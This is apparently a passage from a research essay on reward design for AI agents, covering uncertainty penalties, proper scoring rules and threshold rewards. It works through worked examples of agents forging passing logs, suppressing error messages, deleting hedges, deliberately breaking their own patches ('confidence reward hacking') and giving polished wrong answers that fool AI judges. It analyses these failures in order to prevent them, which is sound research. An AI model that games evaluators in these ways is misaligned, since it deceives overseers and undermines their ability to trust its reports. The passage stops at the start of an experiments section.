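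An agent that reads its logs before reporting can combine the two habits, attaching good logs and using words to hide bad ones. For a patch that has failed, an honest report earns 0 and a lie earns V(q). If the lie produces a belief of 0.7 and λ = 0.5, the penalty cuts its reward from 0.70 to about 0.60, which is still well above 0. Training under such a rule would discourage half-convincing lies, but more by favouring better lies than by favouring confession.

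An uncertainty penalty can make forgery worthwhile at a detection rate that would otherwise deter it. Suppose the agent can forge passing logs, and the evaluator detects a forgery with probability d and then drops its belief to 0. Forging earns 1 − d on average. If the score equals p, forging beats silence when d is below 0.4. With λ = 0.5, it does so when d is below 0.52, because silence now earns less.

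The penalty leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged, so λ doesn't affect the choice between forging and confessing. A separate fine F for detected forgery does affect it. Confessing is the better choice when dF is greater than 1 − d, so if the evaluator catches half of all forgeries, the fine must be larger than 1.

### Hedges that cost nothing to remove

Deleting "I am not sure" is easier for an agent than forging a log. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It answers 50 plainly and gets 90% of them right, and it hedges on the other 50 and gets 50% right. An evaluator that trusts these signals assigns the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of being correct. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 0.855 and 0.375, for an average of 0.615. If the agent drops its hedges and the evaluator doesn't adjust, every answer scores 0.855.

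An evaluator that learns the agent has stopped hedging will assign 0.7 to every answer, because a plain answer no longer carries information. The score falls to 0.595, slightly below the score for honest hedging. The agent still has no reason to return to hedging, because the evaluator would assign 0.5 to a hedged answer, which would score only 0.375. The evaluator also no longer knows which answers to check.

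A rule that deducts a fixed amount for hedged wording is harder to correct. The evaluator can learn to ignore tone when forming its belief, but the deduction still applies, so the agent keeps leaving hedges out. The agent has no reason to look up the answer instead of just deleting the hedge unless the evaluator also checks whether the answer is right.

Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that cannot be verified and do not themselves change the sender's payoff. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) restates a result by Lipnowski and Ravid for senders whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does. In equilibrium, every message the sender uses must earn the same payoff, since otherwise the sender would switch to the better one. When λ is 1 or less, the score always rises with p, so every wording used in equilibrium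 must produce the same belief, and the evaluator learns nothing from it.

Wording can carry information if false claims are penalized. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), senders who are penalized for lying still inflate their claims, but predictably enough that sophisticated receivers can infer the truth. Naive receivers take the claims literally and are deceived. Full decoding requires that there be no upper limit on what a sender can claim. Stated confidence has one, because nothing is stronger than "certain". Kartik finds in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that some senders then cluster at the highest messages, however large the penalty for lying. An evaluator could therefore decode moderately confident answers but could not tell agents who are sure from those who are nearly sure.

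Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that more information gets through when some receivers are naive than when all are strategic, although language becomes inflated and decisions biased. This result assumes that the sender and receivers partly share goals. A financial analyst who wants clients to buy somewhat more than they should has a reason to limit the exaggeration, because the most trusting clients would otherwise buy more than even the analyst wants. An agent whose score always rises with the evaluator's belief has no such reason to limit its exaggeration.

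### Evaluators with predictable errors

Some evaluators respond too much or too little to evidence. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020), the standard analysis of such evaluators, covers errors that depend only on the prior and the belief a Bayesian would have reached. A distortion function D turns the Bayesian belief q into the evaluator's actual belief D(q). The agent then faces the reward V(D(q)), and can find its best policy by applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's concave-envelope method to this new curve instead of to V.

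For example, a cautious evaluator might move only half as far as the evidence warrants. Good logs would raise its belief from 0.6 to 0.8, and bad logs would lower it to 0.3. The reward curve is still convex, so full disclosure remains the best policy. With λ = 0.5, full disclosure gives an average reward of 0.51, compared with 0.48 for disclosing nothing. This gain of 0.03 is a quarter of the 0.12 gain with a Bayesian evaluator. An evaluator that responds weakly to evidence therefore needs a much larger penalty to get the same effort from the agent.

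Double counting has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, every working patch passes the test, as do half of the broken ones, so a pass justifies a belief of 0.75. If the agent lists the same test under two names and the evaluator treats the results as independent, a pass raises the belief to 0.86. With λ = 0.5, the agent's average reward is then 0.64, compared with 0.60 from conclusive logs and 0.53 from reporting the weak test once. Five copies would raise the average to 0.78. Economists call this error correlation neglect, and de Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender can get close to its ideal outcome by exploiting it.

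A receiver's errors in updating do not always help the sender. The sender does best with a gullible receiver who adopts any suggested belief, and worst with one who never updates. De Clippel and Zhang prove that there is no general ranking among a large class of updating rules between these extremes, including Bayes' rule, when the sender's goals can take any form.

Kobayashi (2025), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, applies their method to the prosecutor and the judge. A judge whose belief moves half as far as the evidence warrants will convict only when a Bayesian would put the probability of guilt at 0.7 or higher. The prosecutor's best investigation then convicts 43 defendants in 100, 30 guilty and 13 innocent, compared with 60 under a Bayesian judge. This judge gets 87 verdicts right, and the Bayesian gets 70. A judge whose belief moves one and a half times as far as the evidence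 warrants convicts 69 and gets only 61 verdicts right. The first judge's scepticism would be a mistake with neutral evidence, but here it protects her from evidence that the prosecutor designed to be barely sufficient.

Kobayashi shows that releasing evidence in two stages helps the prosecutor against the overreacting judge and hurts him against the underreacting one, who resists anew at each stage. With a Bayesian judge, the number of stages makes no difference. According to *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2020), wishful receivers are easier to persuade to take risks with a high potential payoff and harder to persuade to be cautious. An evaluator who badly wants a fix might therefore accept weak evidence for merging a patch and resist stronger evidence for delaying it.

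### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An evaluator can also reason sensibly about what it observes and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent influences those observations. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from people's preferences between pairs of outputs. In the paper's model, the person sees a log instead of the full sequence of events, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the log they think reflects the better outcome. Training then maximises how good the person believes the agent's work is, on average, rather than its actual quality.

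Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent looks better than an optimal agent would, and the person overestimates it more. In overjustification, the person underestimates the trained agent less than they would an optimal one, but the trained agent does worse work. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which keeps the supervisor well informed but leaves no time to plan. Lang and colleagues prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same log, and training selects a suboptimal agent over the optimal one, that agent must show at least one of these faults.

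In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and then tries to install CUDA, a software toolkit, which adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. A failure the user can see therefore totals −4. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose the user considers a hidden failure 5 points worse than an open one, for a total of −9. If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure. If the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is 0.4, the expected total is −3. This is higher than the −4 for an open failure, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

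Above a suspicion of 0.5, hiding failures no longer benefits the agent, but suspicion also discourages it from stopping when it should. If CUDA is very unlikely to install, the agent should stop after the drivers. A suspicious user would read the resulting log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent learns to attempt the CUDA installation anyway, with full logging.

In the other example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library, which is worth 5 points if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The default, quiet log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose log would prove success, but the user dislikes reading it, which takes 1 point off a success. If installation succeeds half the time, a quiet attempt is worth 2 points on average, a verbose one 1.5 and no attempt 0. Yet training never favours the quiet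 attempt. If the user thinks the probability that silence means success is above 0.3, the agent skips NumPy and still gets credit for it. Below 0.3, the agent uses the verbose log.

None of this requires a confidence-dependent reward, since the user in these examples judges only by expected value. Lang and colleagues do not consider an uncertainty penalty, but we can work out its effect from their numbers. Suppose we subtract λ times the variance of the user's estimate from the score. This variance is the counterpart of p(1−p) for outcomes worth different amounts. In the CUDA example, a suspicion of 0.4 gives the ambiguous log a variance of 24, so λ = 0.05 is enough to make open failure score better. But if the user's suspicion is only 0.01, λ has to be nearly 5. The penalty therefore works when the evaluator knows it is in doubt but does little when it mistakenly trusts the agent.

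In the NumPy example, the agent skips the installation when the user reads silence as success with probability 0.9. With λ above 1.33, the agent instead installs the library with verbose logging. This replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification and raises the true value from 0 to 1.5, although the best policy has a true value of 2.

Lang and colleagues tested their examples with simulated users. The points at which behaviour switched matched the theory exactly for CUDA and in all but four cases for NumPy. They also tried a training method that takes the user's beliefs into account. It found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary training failed, though they acknowledge that one of the three was luck. Even perfect knowledge of the user's beliefs may not be enough. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so it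 is impossible to tell from the user's preferences how much they value each version separately.

In follow-up work, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents the evaluator's belief as a judgement of how strongly the AI's behaviour shows various features. This is more realistic than assigning a probability to every possible sequence of events, but it can still leave some ambiguity about what the evaluator values. Another follow-up, *RLHS* (2025), points out that people may mispredict how an AI's advice will affect them later, a separate source of error that a complete log would not fix.

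In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a monitor that reads the agent's full record and reports deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses marks if the verifier confirms it. The researchers prove that the agent behaves honestly if its expected loss exceeds its gain from the evaluator's mistakes. The result generalises the condition on the fine F and still holds when the verifier makes moderate errors. In their experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the best alternative.

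Such schemes need access to the record. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open files one at a time. Under default conditions, none of them did so in any of 60 sessions, though some had explicitly agreed to. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. Shin also argues from information theory that no reader can reliably tell from text alone whether a model complied, but this is strictly true only if the model writes the same thing in both cases. The tests used models that were already trained, so they do not show that text-only rewards caused the behaviour.

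### Choosing work that is easy to check

An agent can also avoid the uncertainty penalty without misleading the evaluator, by choosing work that is easier to check. Suppose a coding agent can fix a crash in two ways. A redesign works with probability 0.8, but no available test can confirm it, so an accurate evaluator gives it a probability of 0.8 and the score is 0.8 − 0.16λ. A simpler patch works with probability 0.7, and tests show for certain whether it worked, so its average score is 0.7 for any λ, with no penalty. The simpler patch has the higher average score when λ exceeds 0.625.

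In general, an agent can give up as much as λq(1−q) in quality to make its work checkable without lowering its score, where q is the quality of the uncheckable work. With λ = 1, an uncheckable patch with an even chance of working scores no better than a checkable one with a 25% chance. Unlike exaggeration, this tradeoff arises even when the evaluator makes no errors.

Accepting the simpler patch's lower success rate can be reasonable, because an evaluator can correct work it is able to check. If the agent gets one more independent try whenever the tests reject the simpler patch, the overall success rate is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, better than the redesign's 0.8. Even without another try, the evaluator can discard a patch that fails. Out of 100 redesigns, 80 help and 20 do unnoticed damage, while out of 100 simpler patches, 70 help and the tests catch the other 30. The simpler patches are therefore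 worth more if a bad patch does more than half as much harm as a good one does good.

The argument fails when neither correction nor rejection is possible, or when a bad result does little harm. In those cases, the evaluator gives up 0.1 in quality and gains only reassurance. Much valuable work is also hard to check, including research ideas, fixes for rare faults and designs whose benefits appear years later. A penalty large enough to discourage unchecked patches may steer an agent away from such work. What counts as checkable also depends on the evaluator's tools, so a developer who builds a better test for the redesign gets the evidence without losing quality.

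A single λ cannot suit all these cases, because the harm from accepting bad work varies between tasks. The deduction makes most sense when it reflects that harm and not just the evaluator's aversion to uncertainty.

### When certain failure beats a doubtful attempt

The very large penalty discussed earlier scored a doubtful patch below one known to be broken. This can happen whenever λ exceeds 1, because the reward is then negative for every belief between 0 and 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, a patch that the evaluator thinks has a 30% chance of working scores −0.12. The agent could raise its score to 0 by adding an obvious syntax error, which would make the evaluator certain that the patch fails.

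Improvement can also lower the score: raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% changes it from −0.08 to −0.12. On hard tasks, where early attempts rarely succeed, training would push the agent towards giving up. The problem affects only attempts that leave the evaluator in doubt. If conclusive tests are available, an attempt with a 30% chance of success scores 0.30 on average, well above certain failure.

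When the reward curve falls and then rises, the agent's words alone can again inform the evaluator. With λ = 2, beliefs of 0 and 0.5 both score 0. Suppose 25 of 100 patches work. The agent could admit that 50 are broken and say that the other 50, including all the working ones, might work. Both messages score 0, so the agent has no reason to lie. Steg and colleagues show that any informative arrangement of this kind can break down if the agent cares even slightly about the truth in the wrong way, although some survive a range of small changes in the agent's preferences.

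A developer who wants a large penalty without rewarding sabotage can set negative scores to zero. The curve remains convex, so full disclosure is still the best policy when the evaluator is accurate, and an obvious failure no longer scores higher than a doubtful attempt. But with λ = 2, every probability of success from 0 to 0.5 then scores zero, so an agent whose work nobody can check gains nothing by improving its chances from 10% to 40%.

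## Theory: scoring confidence against what turns out to be true

Exaggeration increases the reward under an uncertainty penalty because nobody compares the evaluator's belief with the result. Often the developer could make that comparison, for example by checking whether the crash returns after the patch goes in, or by running tests that the agent never sees. The developer can then score the evaluator's confidence, or the agent's own, by how well it matched the result. Statisticians worked out how to do this for weather forecasts and other predictions, and the uncertainty penalty is one term of their general formula.

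### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability, q, and an outcome into a score. The outcome is 1 if the patch works and 0 if it doesn't. Let p now stand for the true chance of success, meaning the share of similar patches that work. An evaluator's belief equals p when it is accurate but not when the evaluator has been misled. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get the highest expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by stating the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a lower expected score.

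Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever weather occurs. If she believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain, reporting those numbers earns her 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, while declaring sun certain earns her 0.70. For the patch that works 60% of the time, the same rule gives an average score of 0.52 for stating 0.6 and 0.60 for stating 1.

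The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error. The penalty is (q − outcome)², so it is (1−q)² if the patch works and q² if it doesn't. The average penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q−p)² + p(1−p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects, because the outcome is uncertain. For the patch, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 0.6, 0.33 for stating 0.9 and 0.40 for stating 1.

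Small misstatements of confidence add very little to the average penalty. Stating 0.65 instead of 0.6 adds only 0.0025, while the honest penalty on a single patch is either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on the outcome. Training therefore needs many scored answers to correct small errors in confidence. Rounding does little harm because it also changes the average penalty very little. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *ConfTuner* that a model choosing from a fixed list of confidence levels minimises its expected Brier penalty by choosing the level closest to p.

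### The curve behind every proper rule

Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no outcome has the form

S(q, outcome) = G(q) + G′(q)(outcome − q),

where G is a convex curve and G′ is its slope. This is the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage, who published it in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy with a general characterisation for finitely many outcomes in 1956. G(q) is the average score of an honest forecaster who believes q.

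Geometrically, the formula describes the line tangent to the curve at q. The score is the line's height at 1 if the patch works and at 0 if it fails.

For the Brier score, the curve is G(q) = −q(1−q) and its slope is 2q − 1. If the patch works, the formula gives

−q(1−q) + (2q−1)(1−q) = −(1−q)².

If the patch fails, it gives

−q(1−q) − q(2q−1) = −q².

At q = 0.6, the line passes through −0.24 with a slope of 0.2, so it reaches −0.16 at 1 and −0.36 at 0. These values are the negatives of the two Brier penalties.

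The picture also shows why honesty is best. If a forecaster believes p but states q, their expected score is the height at p of the tangent line drawn at q. A convex curve never passes below its tangent lines, so G(p), the expected score for stating p, is at least as high. The vertical gap between the curve and the line at p is the expected loss from misstating, which for the Brier score is (q−p)². Conversely, any proper rule produces a convex curve. For any fixed statement, the expected score is a straight line in p. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score at each p is the highest value among these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex.

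A different curve gives a different proper rule. If G is the negative of entropy, the rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. A forecaster who says the patch is certain to work and is wrong scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier penalty is 1.

When quality varies along a scale, a squared-error penalty still makes it best to state the expected quality. But *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that no scoring rule makes it best to truthfully state the variance, which measures one's uncertainty. A developer can instead ask for the expected quality and the expected square of the quality, score each one, and calculate the variance from the answers.

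All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the average score, which is roughly what training rewards. People who dislike risk may accept a lower average in return for steadier payments. For such people, according to *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), the Savage formula has to apply to how much they value each payment, not to the payment itself.

### Paying for certainty and checking it

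The uncertainty penalty λp(1−p) is λ times the Brier penalty that an honest evaluator expects. Any other concave measure of uncertainty is also the penalty an honest evaluator expects under some scoring rule, because the measure with its sign reversed can serve as G. Entropy, for example, is the expected logarithmic penalty.

However, an evaluator that deducts this amount uses only the first term of the Savage formula, G(q). It omits the second term, G′(q)(outcome − q), the only one that depends on what happened. If the evaluator's beliefs are accurate, the second term averages zero, so omitting it doesn't change the average reward. But if the agent has made the evaluator unjustifiably confident, omitting the term removes the penalty for doing so.

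Suppose a patch has a true 0.6 chance of working and the agent persuades the evaluator that it is certain to work. A reward for certainty alone is then −1 × (1 − 1) = 0, the highest possible. The Brier score is 0 for the 60 in 100 such patches that work and −1 for the 40 that don't, an average of −0.40. An honest 0.6 would average −0.24 under either rule. Compared with honesty, false certainty therefore raises the agent's reward by 0.24 when only certainty is rewarded and lowers it by an average of 0.16 under the Brier score.

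The earlier reward V(q) = q − λq(1−q) also pays for the evaluator's estimate of quality. To check both parts, replace the estimate with the outcome itself and the expected Brier penalty with the actual one. The reward becomes outcome − λ(q − outcome)², and its average is

p − λp(1−p) − λ(q−p)² = V(p) − λ(q−p)².

The agent receives the old reward calculated at the true chance, minus a penalty for any gap between the evaluator's belief and that chance. The averages below are for a true chance of 0.6 and λ = 1.

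| Evaluator's belief q | Certainty alone, −q(1−q) | Brier score, −(q − outcome)² | Unchecked reward, V(q) | Checked reward, outcome − (q − outcome)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.20 |

The agent still has an incentive to disclose when the evaluator's confidence is checked against the truth. If the agent attaches conclusive logs, the evaluator becomes certain and is right each time, so the average reward rises from 0.36 to 0.60, as it did under the unchecked penalty.

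The checked rule also removes the agent's reason to hide bad logs after reading them. With λ = 0.5 and an evaluator that stays at 0.6, silence about a failed patch earned 0.48 under the unchecked rule, and disclosure earned 0. Under the checked rule, silence earns −0.5 × 0.36 = −0.18, forging a convincing pass earns −0.5, and disclosure still earns 0. For a patch that works, attaching the logs raises the reward from 0.92 to 1. In both cases the agent does best by moving the evaluator's belief towards the actual result, even if the agent hasn't committed to disclosing and the evaluator doesn't treat silence as bad news.

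A drawback is that the agent also loses reward for errors it didn't cause. An evaluator that ignores good logs and keeps its confidence at 0.6 lowers the score of an agent that has disclosed everything. A developer can avoid this by asking the agent to state its own confidence and using that as q. The algebra is the same, and the agent now gains by finding out whether its work is right. Running conclusive tests before stating its confidence raises its average reward from 0.36 to 0.60.

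### Failing on purpose

Proofs of properness assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome. That holds for a meteorologist predicting rain, but not for a coding agent, which can break its own patch. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that makes an attempt with a 60% chance of success and reports 60% confidence averages −0.24. If it adds an obvious syntax error and reports a confidence of 0, it always gets the maximum score of 0. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence earns the same score if the grader counts it as wrong. Measures of calibration would not detect the problem, because an agent that always fails and always says so is perfectly calibrated.

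Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and observed it in training. They consider rewards that pay f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the agent's stated confidence, and they set three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises with q and g falls, so confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
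- Proper scoring: for an answer with true chance p, the average reward pf(q) + (1−p)g(q) is highest only at q = p.
- Best effort: the honest average, pf(p) + (1−p)g(p), rises with p, so an agent always gains by becoming more likely to be right.

Tan and colleagues call a reward "non-hackable" if it meets all three conditions, and "weakly" non-hackable if it meets versions of them that allow ties. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, is weakly non-hackable. It gives the agent no reason to fail on purpose, but it also doesn't encourage the agent to state its confidence honestly.

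The conditions are easier to check in the Savage picture, where the reward for a right answer, f(q), is the height at 1 of the line tangent to a convex curve at q, and the reward for a wrong answer, g(q), is the line's height at 0. As q increases, the line's slope increases, so f(q) rises and g(q) falls. Interpretability therefore follows from properness, as Tan and colleagues also prove.

Best effort is a separate requirement. The difference f(q) − g(q) is the slope of G, so the condition means that the honest curve must never slope downward. A convex curve's slope is lowest at its left end, so a developer only has to check there. In Tan and colleagues' theorem, this becomes the requirement that, when confidence is almost zero, a right answer must score at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this requirement because it gives the right answer about −1 and the wrong one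 about 0.

An agent that could be right 80% of the time can imitate one that is right 40% of the time by answering properly in half of the cases, writing gibberish in the rest, and stating a confidence of 0.4 throughout. It stays calibrated, and it gains whenever the honest curve is higher at 0.4 than at 0.8. But the curve is convex, so its highest point between 0 and the agent's true ability is always at one end. The best policy is therefore either full effort or complete failure, and the agent can choose between them separately for each question. Tan and colleagues warn that such selective failure is hard to notice if overall accuracy still improves during training.

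### How much weight to put on calibration

Adding a reward for being right can restore the incentive to try. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtract the Brier penalty. They prove that the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

The result depends on how heavily the Brier penalty counts. If the reward is the outcome minus k times the penalty, an honest agent averages

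p − kp(1−p),

which is the uncertainty penalty formula with k in place of λ. Its slope is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k, so the curve rises everywhere only if k is at most 1. A larger k brings back the incentive for sabotage that a λ above 1 created, even though the developer now checks the outcome.

Tan and colleagues list the k = 2 reward as non-hackable for confidence levels above 0.25, because the curve starts to rise at that point. But an honest agent with a 40% chance of success still averages −0.08, and it can get 0 by failing on purpose if it is allowed to state a confidence of 0. Such guarantees hold only when the agent cannot state a confidence below the range they cover.

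With k = 1, the average reward under honest reporting is p², so improvement always increases the average reward, but only slightly on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, compared with 0.10 when the reward depends only on correctness. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A smaller k evens out these gains but weakens the penalty for false confidence.

Damani and colleagues extend their proof to any proper rule whose scores are bounded, provided that correctness has enough weight. The logarithmic score is unbounded, and no finite weight on correctness is enough for it, because its slope falls to minus infinity near p = 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that when correctness and the logarithmic score have equal weights, the agent can expect a higher reward from failing on purpose on any question it has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Their workable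 version multiplies the logarithmic score by about 0.19 and sets the lowest confidence the agent can state at 1/202.

A developer may want the agent not to attempt questions it will probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest shifting a non-hackable reward so that its honest average falls until confidence reaches a chosen level, then rises. This is risky because an abstention counts as a wrong answer under their rewards. Applied to the k = 1 reward at a confidence of 0.5, the shift turns the honest average into (p − 0.5)². An agent with a 90% chance of success would average 0.16 by trying, but could get nearly 0.25 by failing on purpose and reporting a confidence close to zero. Giving abstention its own score is safer.

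### A penalty that sets a confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −x. Answering earns p − (1−p)x on average. For answering and abstaining to be equally good at a chance of t, x must satisfy t = (1−t)x, so the penalty is

x = t/(1−t).

With this penalty, answering has an expected score of (p−t)/(1−t), which is positive only when p is above t. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 requires a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess is better than abstaining. Some exams also deduct marks for wrong answers. A deduction of a quarter of a mark sets the threshold at 20%, the success rate of blind guessing among five options.

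*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that AI benchmarks state such a threshold in their instructions. For a threshold of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above a 67% chance of being correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

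Multiplying all three scores by 1 − t and then adding t gives an equivalent rule, in which a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. Yue and Vance's training rule has this form with t = 0.5, except that an answer scores 1 if an AI judge accepts it, rather than if it is true. Their model should therefore answer whenever the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer, whether or not the answer is likely to be right.

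This rule records only whether the agent's confidence is above or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, an agent that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, so the score does not distinguish them.

### Averaging over many thresholds

A developer can recover the difference by asking for a confidence and applying many thresholds at once. Imagine a group of users who each have their own threshold t. If the agent states q, users with thresholds up to q accept its answer, and the others treat it as an abstention. Let w(t) be the weight that the developer gives to threshold t. The total reward for a right answer is

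f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt,

and the total for a wrong answer is

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) · t/(1−t) dt.

With weights w(t) = 2(1−t), these become

f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1−q)² and g(q) = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

This is Damani and colleagues' reward, 1 for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same reward by rescaling the threshold rule so that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, then averaging over all thresholds equally. The rescaling multiplies the original scores by 2(1−t), which supplies the weights, and adds 2t − 1, which averages to zero.

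The agent does best by stating the true chance, because that leads to the right decision for every user, whatever their threshold. If the true chance is 0.6 and the agent states 0.9, it also answers users with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, and each of those answers loses marks on average. The agent also has no reason to fail on purpose, because greater accuracy never lowers what an honest agent can earn from any user, and so never lowers the average.

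The weights 2(1−t) favour lenient users. The weighted average threshold is one third, and users who demand near certainty get very little weight. The original rule in *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) gives all thresholds equal weight. A right answer then scores q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1−q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.99 instead of 0.6 lowers the average score from 0.23 to −0.85. The same exaggeration lowers the average Brier-based reward from 0.36 to 0.21.

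Equal weighting also penalizes overstatement more than understatement. When the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.8 loses 0.077 on average, while stating 0.4 loses 0.038. The Brier-based reward subtracts 0.04 in both cases. Tan and colleagues construct other weightings, some of which penalize overstatement more and some understatement. The choice of weighting should depend on the harm users would suffer. For example, a medical tool whose users act only on near certainty needs a rule that gives high thresholds more weight.

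Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds produces every weakly non-hackable reward with smooth f and g, provided the developer can add one constant to the reward for right answers and another to the reward for wrong answers. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. They note that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived nearly the same integrals in 1966, but without the best-effort condition. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) attributes a related formula for all proper rules to Schervish. A developer can therefore start by deciding which users matter without ruling out any smooth reward that meets the weak conditions.

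### When the outcome is missing or the answer key is wrong

Every checked reward needs an outcome to check against, but developers use human raters and AI judges mainly for work whose quality they can't verify directly. The outcome is therefore often missing where manufactured confidence is most likely.

Checking a random sample is enough in principle. If a developer verifies one patch in ten and scores only those, every statement's average score shrinks by the same factor, so honesty still earns the highest average score. But the sample must not depend on the evaluator's confidence. If the developer verifies only the patches the evaluator is unsure about, an agent can avoid the check by making the evaluator certain, and the reward again depends on certainty alone.

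Some methods don't require knowing the outcome. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", which asks each expert for a forecast and for a prediction of what the others will say. Experts earn more for predicting the others well and for holding views that are more common than the group predicted. A related method, peer prediction, can be used when students grade one another's homework because the instructor has no time. Under both methods, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no expert gains by lying while the others are honest. The guarantee doesn't cover experts who all change their answers together, as copies of one model might during training.

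Experts who share a reward can also exploit a proper rule when the outcome is known. Suppose two experts believe an event has probability 0.4 and 0.8, respectively. If both report the average, 0.6, their combined Brier penalty falls by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. They gain by hiding their disagreement, which the evaluator could have used.

Errors in the answer key are more serious, because the agent learns to predict the key instead of the truth. Suppose an AI judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an 80% chance of being accepted, so under a proper rule the agent does best by stating 0.8. A key that rejects right answers lowers the stated confidence instead. If it rejects one right answer in five and accepts no wrong ones, an agent that is sure of its answer should state only 0.8. When these error rates are known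 and fixed, a developer can convert the stated confidence back to the chance of being right.

That correction fails if the agent can influence the errors. Suppose it can write a careful answer that is right 60% of the time and that the judge accepts 10% of the time when it is wrong. The chance of acceptance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. A more polished answer is right 50% of the time, but the judge accepts it 60% of the time when it is wrong, so its chance of acceptance is 0.80. With Damani and colleagues' reward, the careful answer averages 0.64² = 0.41 and the polished one averages 0.80² = 0.64. The agent does best by giving the worse answer and claiming 80% confidence in it. Under the threshold rule with t = 0.75, it should also give the polished answer instead of abstaining, although that answer is wrong half the time.

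*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that language models used as graders may sometimes accept incorrect bluffs, and Tan and colleagues list grading errors as a limitation of their method. A proper rule only makes the stated confidence match the grader's verdicts. If the agent can get favorable verdicts by sounding certain, the rule rewards it for doing so.

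## Experiments: how people and AI judges mark confident and hedged answers

Whether a confident tone earns an answer better marks depends on the grader. Psychologists have long tested how people respond to confident advice, and computer scientists have more recently tested AI judges and reward models. Both people and AI graders tend to mark down answers that open with "I am not sure". People are more tolerant of informative doubt, such as a probability or a range, and they seem to ignore hedges when they can check the answer. Many AI judges have rejected correct answers because of a hedge, although the better recent ones do so less often.

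### A confident manner and certain content

An adviser can sound confident while giving uncertain advice, such as "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win this ..." In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) separated the adviser's confidence from the uncertainty of the advice. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice and then forecast an uncertain event.

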